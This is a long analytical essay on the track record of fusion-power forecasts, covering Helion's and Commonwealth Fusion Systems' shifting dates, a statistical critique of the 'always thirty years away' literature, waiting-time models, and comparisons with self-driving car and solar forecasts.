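Helion announced in 2023 that it would supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts from its first power plant, now under construction in Malaga, Washington. On its website in May 2025, the company expected the plant, Orion, to "start producing electricity by 2028" and to reach at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up period. In July, Helion (2025) said it was on track to provide Microsoft with energy by 2028. As late as February 2026, Kirtley told Power Magazine that the company was focused on "getting reliable power onto the grid by 2028".

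Helion has since changed its wording. On *The world's first fusion power plant*, its web page about Orion, the company now promises "initial operations" in 2028 without defining the term, which could mean selling electricity or firing a first pulse. Helion also uses the new phrase for its 2023 agreement, which the page's timeline describes as one to build a facility "designed to deliver" at least 50 megawatts and begin initial operations in 2028. Someone who read only this page would not know that the company had earlier made a firmer promise.

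The Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages, makes the change visible. Neuhauser links to a copy from 11 December 2025 that still has the sentence about 50 megawatts after a ramp-up. An auditor can compare copies like this to narrow down when a claim changed, though not why. For example, an early copy of Helion's July 2025 press release has a subheading about delivering electricity to Microsoft by 2028. A later copy lacks the subheading but still has the same promise in the text below, so someone may simply have redesigned the page.

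In summer 2026 Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in Boston that "in no universe" would 50 megawatts reach full operation in 2028. This is the least significant of the changes. Her statement is consistent with the 2023 commitment, which Scientific American reports was to open the plant by 2028 and supply the 50 megawatts by 2029. However, Helion has acknowledged that full power might not come until 2030, which could add a year.

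Siebens also said that the Microsoft contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". Neither company has published the contract, and Microsoft declined to comment to Neuhauser, who notes that it is unclear whether being connected includes supplying electricity. A plant can be connected to the grid and only draw power from it. The wording also gives Helion up to a year longer than a strict reading of "by 2028", which would require electricity before the year began. According to GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed*, Helion faces financial penalties from Microsoft and from Constellation, the company handling the power sale, if it misses the deadline. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell which event would trigger those penalties.

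An auditor could write a better criterion today, such as "By 31 December 2028, Orion's grid meter shows that the plant sent out more electricity than it drew over at least one 24-hour period." Helion could accept or reject that wording, and either answer would be informative.

The evidence on whether Orion will meet such a test is mixed. Construction has begun on the generator building, and in June 2026 Washington State granted Helion the two licences it needed. But in May GeekWire reported that the company was building Tiny Merge, a device less than one-eighth the size of Polaris, to study how the plasma rings form and merge. Helion planned to have it running by the end of the summer, leaving about two years to put the lessons into the plant's final design. Merging the rings is the first step in the plant's operation, and it is late to still be researching it. Kirtley accepts that the schedule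 is risky, and GeekWire's *Helion gives behind the scenes tour of secretive 60 foot fusion* quotes him as saying that fusion is "worth being aggressive". People usually talk that way about targets, and if Orion's date is one, Helion has never published a forecast to go with it.

News since Neuhauser's report adds little. On 15 September Helion announced another $35 million from investors (Stiffler 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*), and that same week TechSpot still described 2028 as the company's target for supplying Microsoft. The headline of a 1 October post on a blog hostile to climate policy, *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable* (Worrall 2026), goes well beyond anything Neuhauser reported. An auditor should record the headline as a claim about Helion and look for the company's own words before treating it as an admission.

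### The dispute over the physics

Two papers published in 2026 question whether Helion's approach can work. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", but admitted that he is pessimistic about every fusion company's chances of making electricity.

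Karl Lackner and colleagues at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics made a narrower criticism in comments on a 2023 paper by Kirtley and his colleague Richard Milroy. Helion's projected energy gains depend on keeping the ions, the nuclei that fuse, much hotter than the electrons around them, because heat that reaches the electrons is largely wasted. Lackner's group argued that ordinary collisions pass heat from ions to electrons, which makes the requirements "much more demanding" than Helion's analysis suggests.

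Helion agrees that the heat leaks but disputes that this matters. Its pulses last from hundreds of microseconds to milliseconds, and the company argues that enough fusion and energy recovery can happen before the temperatures even out. It answers Nicolas partly by saying its coils recover energy more efficiently than historical estimates suggest. These replies are reasonable in principle, but checking whether the plasma fuses faster than it cools requires performance data, and Helion has published very little.

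John Slough, whose research led to Helion and who has since split with the company, raised a separate objection, telling Scientific American that slamming the rings together at such speeds makes the plasma so unstable that it loses the magnetic field holding it. Kirtley replied that Slough relies on "dated" one-dimensional models and that many instabilities don't have time to grow. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and considers direct recovery a real advantage if it works, said that without more data "it is hard to fully assess where they're headed". Carter's view of the physics seems right, and it is a reason to put less weight on the 2028 date, because the people best placed to check that date don't have the data to do so.

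### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which spun out of MIT in 2018, is easier to check. It has raised $4 billion and is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC's designers published their physics case in a series of papers in the Journal of Plasma Physics in 2020, so outside physicists could examine the calculations years before the machine was ready.

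CFS has also missed dates. In September 2021, when the company tested its first large magnet, MIT gave 2025 as the target for completing SPARC. In August 2026 Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive, said SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The same month, Shankland wrote on the company's blog that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" (2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The target has slipped by at least a year over five years, a rate of 0.2 or more. Neither 2026 statement gives a date. The completion percentage could refer to parts, money or hours of work, and the remaining fifth includes final assembly, when problems with individual parts tend to show up.

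CFS's milestone is much better defined than Helion's. CFS says that SPARC will reach Q above 1, which physicists know how to measure. After a first plasma at low power, operators will raise the power step by step. Shankland describes two routes to Q above 1. One uses the strongest magnetic field with a less demanding kind of plasma, and the other uses a weaker field with a plasma that holds its heat better.

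If SPARC reached a Q above 1, it would be the first magnetic machine to do so, and the result would be strong evidence that CFS's new superconducting magnets work in a real tokamak. But CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10 and says it has plenty of margin. If the machine reached only 1.5, the company could truthfully announce that it had met its goal, but physicists would want to know why the prediction was so far off.

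Shankland goes too far in writing that Q above 1 "will prove" that CFS has the core physics, engineering, manufacturing and operations for its power plants. Q above 1 is still far from net electricity, and SPARC won't generate any electricity. A successful pulse also wouldn't show that a plant can run for months. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. TechSpot also cites a warning from Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at UCLA, that a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant for months of repairs. ARC, CFS's planned plant in Virginia, would face all these problems and would have to make its own tritium. CFS expects ARC to deliver about 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further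 USD1 billion* (2026).

### The rest of the industry

Two older claims show that large and long-established companies also miss their dates. In October 2014 the defence contractor Lockheed Martin said that it planned to build and test a compact fusion reactor in less than a year and have a prototype within five. It had no prototype when the five years ended in 2019. TAE Technologies, a Californian company founded in 1998 as Tri Alpha Energy, said in early 2019 that commercialisation would come in about five years. It had no commercial reactor in 2024, so the claim failed under any ordinary meaning of "commercialisation".

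Collections of such failures need careful reading because the people who compile them usually favour one side of the debate. Wallace Manheimer, a retired US Navy physicist, argued in *Fusion: It's time to color outside the lines* (2024) that commercial fusion is too far off for private investors to risk their money. He points out that most of the experienced scientists who doubt the start-ups are retired and have no sponsors to please. That makes them freer to speak, but Manheimer also wants the government to move hundreds of millions of dollars into the laser fusion programme he favours.

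The Fusion Industry Association regularly asks fusion companies when they expect fusion power to reach the grid, and most have answered with a date in the 2030s. Such surveys avoid the problem of picking out failures, but the companies answering them need investors to believe their dates. The number of private fusion companies has also doubled in five years, so the average date could stay stable from one survey to the next if new companies with early dates offset older companies moving theirs back. An auditor would need to follow the same companies over time.

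Scientists at public laboratories tend to be more cautious, though they compete for money too. Carter, who led a 2021 report that set a target of 2040 for the first American pilot plant, now thinks the 2030s are feasible. Steven Cowley, who runs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times that he was "confident" a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. But he expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, with a commercial reactor closer to the middle of the century. If he is right, a company that says fusion will be on the grid in the 2030s could also be right, even though nobody could yet buy a fusion plant that pays for itself.

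## Is fusion always thirty years away?

ITER's switch-on date stayed ten years away for 18 years. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the old joke across the whole field and concluded that the phrase "always 30 years away" is "proven wrong, technically speaking". Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, though it is probably partly right. A predicted wait that never gets shorter also isn't always a sign of bad forecasting, though the joke assumes it is.

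### Forty-five texts

Takeda and colleagues searched three academic databases for texts about fusion containing phrases such as "years away", "how many years" and "always years", then used the results to find other sources. They kept 45 texts published between 1986 and 2022, including journal articles, government reports and editorials. From each they took the number of years until fusion would be ready, using the midpoint if the text gave a range. They grouped the numbers by whether they referred to a demonstration plant, meaning the first to send fusion power to the grid, or to the first commercial plant, judging from context if the text didn't specify. A few texts gave more than one number.

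They then fitted a straight line and a curve to each group.

| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 23 | 26 |
| Straight line: change in horizon per calendar year | −0.25 years | −0.43 years |
| Straight line: p-value | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Curve: longest horizon | 29.2 years, in 2006 | 53.0 years, in 2001 |
| Curve: p-value | 0.017 | 0.004 |

The p-value here is the probability of getting a fit at least this good by chance if the horizon had no trend. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Neither straight line comes close to that threshold, so based on the lines alone, the horizon could have been flat since 1986, as in the joke. Both curves have p-values below 0.05, so the evidence against the joke depends on them.

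One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, giving −0.43 for first power generation and −0.25 for commercial plants. The next sentence gives them correctly, and refitting the line to the published values for demonstration plants yields −0.25, so the error is only in the wording. The slopes correspond to slip rates of 0.75 for demonstration plants and 0.57 for commercial plants.

The conclusion people quote comes from the curve for demonstration plants. Takeda and colleagues write that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago and 27.8 years away ten years ago, and that scientists now believe it is 17.8 years away. These figures are the fitted curve's values in 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, and no scientist gave any of them.

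Adding each horizon to its year gives predicted dates of roughly 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The date slipped by 19 years in the first decade, by almost ten in the second and not at all in the third. Takeda and colleagues describe the third decade as accelerating progress. But a horizon that shrinks by ten years in ten years only means that people have stopped postponing the date, though for fusion that would still be a remarkable change.

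If a predicted date stays the same, the number of years left should fall by one each year. In May 2026 Takeda, who co-founded the start-up Kyoto Fusioneering, said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that scientists now believe fusion is only 17.8 years away. The last text in his collection was four years old by then, so the figure should have been about 14. By repeating 17.8, he moved the predicted date from 2040 to 2044.

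### What counted as a forecast

At least eleven of the 26 values for commercial plants come from people repeating the joke or commenting on it. One value of 50 years comes from a sentence in a 2009 article that ends "as the old joke goes". Another comes from a 2011 book whose author wanted to "dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". A value of 30 years comes from a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote, which mentions the "longstanding quip". Searching for "always years" was bound to turn up sentences like these.

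Takeda and colleagues defend counting the jokes as predictions. They argue that a writer can choose which version of the joke to cite, so the number should reflect the writer's own expectations. They may be partly right, because the number in the joke rises and falls much as the curve does. It is 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 in every example from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 onwards. But writers may also copy the version they heard last, and the argument clearly fails for an author who cites the number in order to reject it. Without the eleven jokes, the slope for commercial plants steepens to about −0.6, with a p-value of about 0.23. So the jokes didn't create the downward slope, but the fifteen remaining values are too few and too scattered to establish one.

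Some of the other values have different problems. One of the demonstration values is for a "burning plasma" in 2035, which involves no electricity, and another is for finishing a plant's design. Takeda and colleagues also took a statement that fusion won't power any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest" and entered it as an estimate of eight years, though it only gives a lower limit. A 2005 history of the American programme supplied both 70 and 50 years for commercial fusion, apparently from a single remark that it was "still another fifty years away", counted once from 2025 and once from 2005. The 2005 and 2012 editions of a popular book both put electricity on the grid within 30 years. This is the collection's clearest example of fusion staying thirty years away, but the later edition may simply have kept the earlier one's sentence unrevised.

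These overlaps matter because the p-values are calculated as if each value were independent evidence. The early part of the demonstration curve is also weak, because only one of the curve's values dates from before 2000. That value comes from a 1989 statement that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away", and the past tense suggests that the writer was recalling an older forecast. The claim that fusion was 19.3 years away in 1992 depends almost entirely on that statement.

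Removing it strengthens one part of the paper's case, because the slope of the straight line for demonstration plants goes from −0.25 to −0.57 and its p-value falls to about 0.02. If an auditor also removes a 2004 value, the midpoint of a range from 26 to 66 years, the slope is about −0.4 and the p-value rises to 0.06. The collection therefore moderately supports the claim that published horizons for a first plant have shortened since about 2000, but it provides very little evidence about the 1990s.

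Asking the same question repeatedly is a better method than collecting quotations. The Fusion Industry Association has surveyed companies every year since 2021, when over two-thirds expected fusion electricity to reach the grid in the 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% expected commercial electricity by the 2030s in the 2026 survey. The article presents this as growing confidence, but "over two-thirds" and 71% could easily be the same figure. More importantly, the companies were still naming the same decade five years later.

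That fits the flat end of the curve, but a decade is a wide range, and a company that moved its date from 2031 to 2039 would still give the same answer. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), the association's chief executive wrote that fusion is no longer a dream "perennially deferred" to twenty years from now. Nobody can use these answers to check that claim until well into the 2030s.

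A time horizon also doesn't show how likely the event is. *Is Fusion Too Late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the fall in expert estimates, from over fifty years in the early 2000s to about 20, may signal a turning point. Spitzer is affiliated with both a university and the fusion company Marvel Fusion. The paper also compares investment in fusion with the savings fusion could bring to Europe's energy system. If investors expected to earn those savings, their funding implied a probability of commercial success below 20% in most scenarios. That inference is loose, since no investor could hope to collect all the savings, but a technology can be estimated to be about 20 years away and still have less than one chance in five of commercial success.

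### Where the lines lead

If the published straight lines are projected forward, the horizon reaches zero, meaning that fusion has arrived, in these years:

demonstration: 530.8 − 0.2521 × year = 0, so year ≈ 2105

commercial: 906.8 − 0.4319 × year = 0, so year ≈ 2100

This projection would put a commercial plant on the grid five years before the first plant of any kind, which is impossible because the commercial plant would then be the first. Takeda and colleagues fitted the two lines separately, so nothing kept them in the right order, and they cross around 2091. Takeda and colleagues didn't make this projection, but it shows that their lines are of little use for predicting arrival dates.

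Their curve for demonstration plants is no better. It reaches zero in about 2031, more than seventy years before the line fitted to the same values. It also reaches zero in about 1981 if extended backwards, which would mean that fusion was due immediately then. A third possible shape is a horizon that keeps shrinking by the same proportion and so never reaches zero. Popik records an example from the newsgroup poster who put fusion 25 years away in 2006 and added that it would be about a fortnight away by the end of the 23rd century.

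Rafelski and Steinmetz replotted the collection in 2026, adding forecasts made through 2025. They put the year of each prediction on the horizontal axis and the predicted year on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks arrival, where the two years are equal, and no forecast can lie below it. This plot is better than the original because the slope of a fitted line is the slip rate. If fusion were always thirty years away, the forecasts would run parallel to the diagonal, thirty years above it.

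The forecasts in the plot collectively put fusion's arrival around the middle of this century. Yet Rafelski and Steinmetz conclude from the plot that, "trusting the collective wisdom", a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future. To get a much later date, they would have to assume that forecasters will keep postponing at their past rate, which means distrusting the forecasts.

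The authors promote rival approaches to fusion, and the paper discloses that Rafelski is named on patents for some of them. They are also much more hopeful about these approaches, writing that they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were operating before 2039. This forecast gives no probability and doesn't define "operational", and its horizon of under 13 years would put it near the bottom of their own plot.

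### When a constant horizon is honest

Suppose fusion had a known and constant chance of arriving each year, with an average wait of thirty years. After any number of years without fusion, the expected wait would still be thirty years, so somebody who said "thirty years" in 1956, 1986 and 2016 could have been right to say it every time. Statisticians call such a process memoryless. The bus-stop problem in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (2020) includes the same case. If buses come completely at random, ten minutes apart on average, a passenger who has already waited twenty minutes should expect to wait another ten.

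Nobody knows the rate for fusion, but a long wait is evidence about it. If the rate were one arrival every thirty years on average, the probability of seeing no fusion plant in the 71 years since Bhabha's speech in Geneva would be about 9%. If it were one every twenty years, the probability would be about 3%. Someone who has been saying "twenty years" since the 1950s should by now suspect that the rate is lower.

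A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a rate. It has a shape, *a*, which is larger when the forecaster is surer of the rate, and a time in years, *b*, which sets the scale. The weight it gives to a rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The probability of waiting *t* years without an arrival, if the rate is λ, is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ), which is the original distribution with *b* + *t* in place of *b*. Averaging the wait, 1/λ, over this distribution gives

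expected wait = (b + t) ÷ (a − 1), for a greater than 1.

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 10, the expected wait is 10 years at the start. After 20 years without fusion, it is 30 years, because each such year makes the low rates more plausible. The expected date has moved from year 10 to year 50, a slip rate of 2. So a forecaster who learns only that fusion hasn't arrived should postpone the date by two years for every year that passes. By that standard, a constant expected wait is fairly good news, because something must have happened to offset the delay.

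Long waits raise the average a great deal. In this example, the date with even odds is only about 4 years away at the start and 12 years away after 20 years of waiting. People who say that fusion is thirty years away seldom say whether they mean the average or the even-odds date, and here the average is more than twice as far away. The web essay *Survival Times and Probabilities* works through the case where *a* = 1, in which the average is infinite but the even-odds date is still finite.

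This model matches what Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, remembers from "countless briefings and promises". In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to Physics Today, Turchi (2022) wrote that when the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, and after 20 years it was 20 years away. He called fusion a "self-similar problem, where the only time scale is the elapsed time". In the model with *a* = 2, the expected wait is *b* + *t*, so once a programme is much older than *b*, the wait roughly equals the programme's age.

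Forecasters would produce the pattern Turchi described if they had learned nothing from their research about when a reactor would come. This reflects poorly on people who were presenting engineering schedules, but it doesn't mean they were dishonest. Turchi's remark is a recollection rather than a dataset, and it no longer describes what most people in the field publish. The programmes are now about seventy years old, and the forecasts in Takeda's collection from 2022 range from 8 to 28 years.

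Other fields have versions of the same rule. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, Lindy's law holds that expected remaining lifetime is proportional to age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that anything which has lasted some time has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. Under Gott's rule, the absence of fusion power since 1955 has about a one-in-six chance of ending by 2040, the date implied by the demonstration curve. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, also treats each year without AGI as evidence in its estimates.

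The physicist Carlton Caves thinks people use Gott's rule far too freely. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that a prediction from age depends on what the forecaster already believed about how long such things last, and that Gott's rule is right only if the thing has no identifiable time scale. His best example is the Chicago White Sox, who by 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while giving all 30 teams an equal chance each year would have produced 26%. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but Gott's rule used only the length of the wait and left out the number of teams competing.

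Fusion has time scales too, because a reactor takes years to design and build. The chance of grid power in 1961 was therefore zero, whatever anyone believed about the average rate. Caves notes that studying something as it develops can often improve the forecast, so an auditor should ask people whose horizons stay constant what they have learned since their last forecast. A constant horizon is acceptable if they admit that the date is little more than a guess and become less confident as the years pass, but not if they keep presenting detailed schedules with the same assurance after each one fails.

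### What milestones should do to the wait

To account for progress, suppose that fusion needs three steps, completed one after another at the same unknown rate. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 10 as before, each step should take 10 years and the whole job 30. If researchers have completed *k* steps after *t* years, the expected time for each remaining step is (b + t) ÷ (a + k − 1). Completed steps raise the estimated rate, and elapsed time lowers it. After 20 years, the forecast depends heavily on how many steps researchers have completed.

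| Steps completed in 20 years | Expected remaining wait | Expected arrival, counted from the start | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 years | Year 110 | 4 |
| One | 30 years | Year 50 | 1 |
| Two | 10 years | Year 30 | 0 |

In the middle row, fusion is still thirty years away, as it was at the start, but researchers have completed a third of the work. The unchanged estimate accurately reflects real but slow progress. To keep the original date, they would have needed to complete two steps in that time.

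Completing a step immediately shortens the expected wait. If researchers have finished one step by year 20 and complete another the next day, the expected wait drops from 30 years to 10. Ten years of that drop come from having one fewer step left, and the other ten from learning that steps happen faster than researchers had thought. A forecaster who keeps the same date after a milestone is reached either expected it at about that time or didn't consider it a real step.

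The arithmetic works only if people write down the list of steps beforehand and the list turns out to be complete, but fusion researchers have repeatedly found new problems after solving earlier ones. NIF has achieved ignition ten times, Tammy Ma of the Livermore laboratory told Gizmodo. But its lasers fire only one to three times a day, and Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory estimated in the same article that a power plant would need several hundred thousand times as many shots. Ma declined to estimate the wait more precisely than "a decade or five".

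NIF's success is also weak evidence about magnetic machines. Rafelski and Steinmetz point out that the magnetic record for scientific gain, a Q of 0.63, was set at JET in 1997. For most of the nearly thirty years since then, nobody was running a magnetic machine able to pass Q = 1. Years without an attempt are weaker evidence of difficulty than failed attempts would be, so the expected wait should have lengthened by less than the simple model implies. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the start-up Terra Fusion, expects some magnetic designs to pass Q = 1 in the next few years, and machines to produce more energy than all their equipment uses within about ten years. If a well-funded machine like SPARC runs at full power and falls short, forecasters should postpone their dates much more than they would for another decade of construction.

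Turchi compares fusion with electric propulsion for spacecraft, which people also used to say was thirty years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He credits frequent tests, which gave engineers a measure of progress other than the passing years. He fears that fusion experiments are too big and expensive to run that often, and puts his hope in start-ups with smaller, cheaper machines. He works for one of these start-ups, Compact Fusion Systems.

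## Why do near dates keep being promised, and is fusion typical?

Electric propulsion is only one comparison, and whether fusion's record is unusual depends on how forecasts about many other technologies turned out. Several researchers have graded old collections of forecasts.

### How often technology forecasts come true

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the experts used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

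The US Defense Department funded a larger project to find out which forecasting methods work. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports results from a first round of about 300 forecasts. Carie Mullins, one of the paper's four authors, led a bigger round in 2012, described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports a third round, which covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy.

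Two other studies chose their forecasters differently. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used predictions about 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky) reports on a project by Arb Research that graded nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

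| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, 2012 | 1,055 | Event close to the predicted date | Six of eight methods beat a random guess |
| Mullins, 2018 | 435 | Same 30% rule | 35% |
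| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Working system tested, on sale or in experimental use by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |
| Arb Research | 458 | Graders' judgement of right, wrong or ambiguous | 44% of those clearly right or wrong |

The results range from 14% to 76% largely because the tests differ. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, so an event four years early or four years late counts as a failure. Kott and Perconti didn't penalise early arrival and accepted a system built anywhere in the world. They also removed qualifiers, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a plain prediction. Forecasts of a fusion power plant would have failed even this lenient test.

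Graders also differ in how they treat vague forecasts. Mullins set aside 187 of 2,279 forecasts in 2012 because they were not specific, timely, complete or relevant enough, and 8 of 769 in 2018. Kott and Perconti dropped statements like "growing role of information" without publishing how many. Albright's panel graded everything, and its members disagreed most about the ambiguous items. Arb's graders called 69 predictions ambiguous or near misses. Counting those as failures lowers the combined hit rate from 44% to 37%. Most of the three writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb's figure mainly measures whether the predicted events happened, rather than whether they happened on time.

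A hit rate means little unless the reader knows who did the grading, although different graders sometimes reach similar results. Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, regraded Kahn and Wiener's list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000. In 2018, Mullins was able to check 32 forecasts from the same book, and 12 passed the 30% rule. But the grades for the inventor Ray Kurzweil differ widely. Hines reports that Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were dead on, while Luu, a much harsher grader of futurists, gave him 7%. The two may not have graded the same predictions.

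A hit rate also means little without knowing how hard the forecasts were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from these studies, partly because nobody recorded what a simple baseline would have predicted at the time. He is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Karnofsky, by contrast, considers a hit rate of around half respectable for bold predictions, though he was defending his own argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

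Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated how long an event would take to happen as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. Both findings leave out events that still haven't happened, because a timing error is the gap between the predicted date and the actual one. Forecasts of such events lower the hit rate but aren't counted as underestimates. Every date for fusion power that has passed was too early, but this record may be less unusual than the two findings suggest.

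Fusion also gets singled out because it hasn't arrived. Until a technology arrives, every forecast that has come due was too early, and none can yet have proved too pessimistic. Missed dates are therefore ordinary, and fusion stands out mainly for how long the wait has been. Clarke missed too. In 1960 he imagined that factories might use cheap power from thermonuclear reactors to extract metals from seawater before the end of the century.

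### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has predicted self-driving cars almost every year since 2015. His best-known claims include these.

| When and where | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015, to Fortune | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 |
| October 2016, to reporters | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| April 2019, investor event | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 |
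| January 2022, earnings call | Self-driving safer than a human driver | End of 2022 |
| July 2023, earnings call | Self-driving better than a human driver | End of 2023 |
| October 2024, product launch | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 |

Between Musk's first self-driving claim and the one he made in July 2023, about seven and a half years passed and the predicted date moved back six years, a slip rate of 0.8. This rate is approximate because the claims predicted different events. In 2023 Musk called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving, Tesla's software), then made the prediction again.

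Tesla started a taxi service in Austin with safety monitors in June 2025 and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026, according to 刘 (2026), *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper. On a generous reading, the January opening came eight years after Musk's first deadline. Musk had also planned a fleet of 500 cars by the end of 2025, but only about 20 were running unsupervised in June 2026. In August, the headline of Bonk (2026) was still *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, although unsupervised rides had supposedly begun in January.

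Tesla's unsupervised mileage then rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised driving.

Someone who followed only Musk's claims would have missed the arrival of driverless taxis. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Its cars have now driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. In October 2026 Musk celebrated a week in which Tesla had driven more miles than Waymo in Austin, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles per week as Tesla nationwide, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

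Google co-founder Sergey Brin was also too optimistic. In 2012 he said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years, but it took eight. Others were too pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. They gave no date, so nobody can score their prediction, but Google's cars were driving on public roads within about six years.

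A speaker's record is therefore different from a technology's. Musk's missed dates are a good reason to discount the next date he gives, but they gave little reason to doubt that someone would build a driverless taxi.

### Solar power

Official forecasts for solar power went wrong in the opposite direction, by underestimating growth. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, according to The Economist's *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (2024). The 30% rule allows a 21-year forecast a little over six years of error either way, so the IEA's forecast would have been a miss if the world had passed 244 gigawatts any time before late 2023, and it did so seven years before that.

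The IEA describes its long-range figures as scenarios based on stated policies, not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single figure, since governments did adopt new policies. It doesn't cover the agency's five-year forecasts, which are meant to be predictions. The Economist cites an estimate that installations typically exceeded those forecasts by 235% during most of the 2010s. An agency that misses in the same direction year after year should adjust its method, whether its forecasts are too slow or too fast. Forecasts that are too slow also do harm, because a government that believed the IEA in 2009 would have planned power stations and grids for slower growth than occurred.

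Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, came closer, predicting 921 gigawatts by 2030, but the world had more than 1,400 by the end of 2023. Greenpeace had an incentive to exaggerate and was still too cautious, so an auditor can't assume that an interested party's date is too early.

The IEA could have done better by following the trend. Manufacturers make solar panels by the million, and the price has fallen by roughly 20% each time cumulative production has doubled. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication in Kahn and Wiener's list were correct, while no more than about half were correct in any other field. He attributes their accuracy to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were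 best at predicting when.

Fusion power has no price trend, because nobody has sold a fusion plant, but it once had a performance trend. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the triple product, which multiplies the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat, rose about as fast as the number of transistors on a computer chip. Then progress in tokamaks stalled while researchers waited for a bigger machine. Someone extrapolating this trend in 1995 would have expected a working reactor long before now.

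### The planning fallacy

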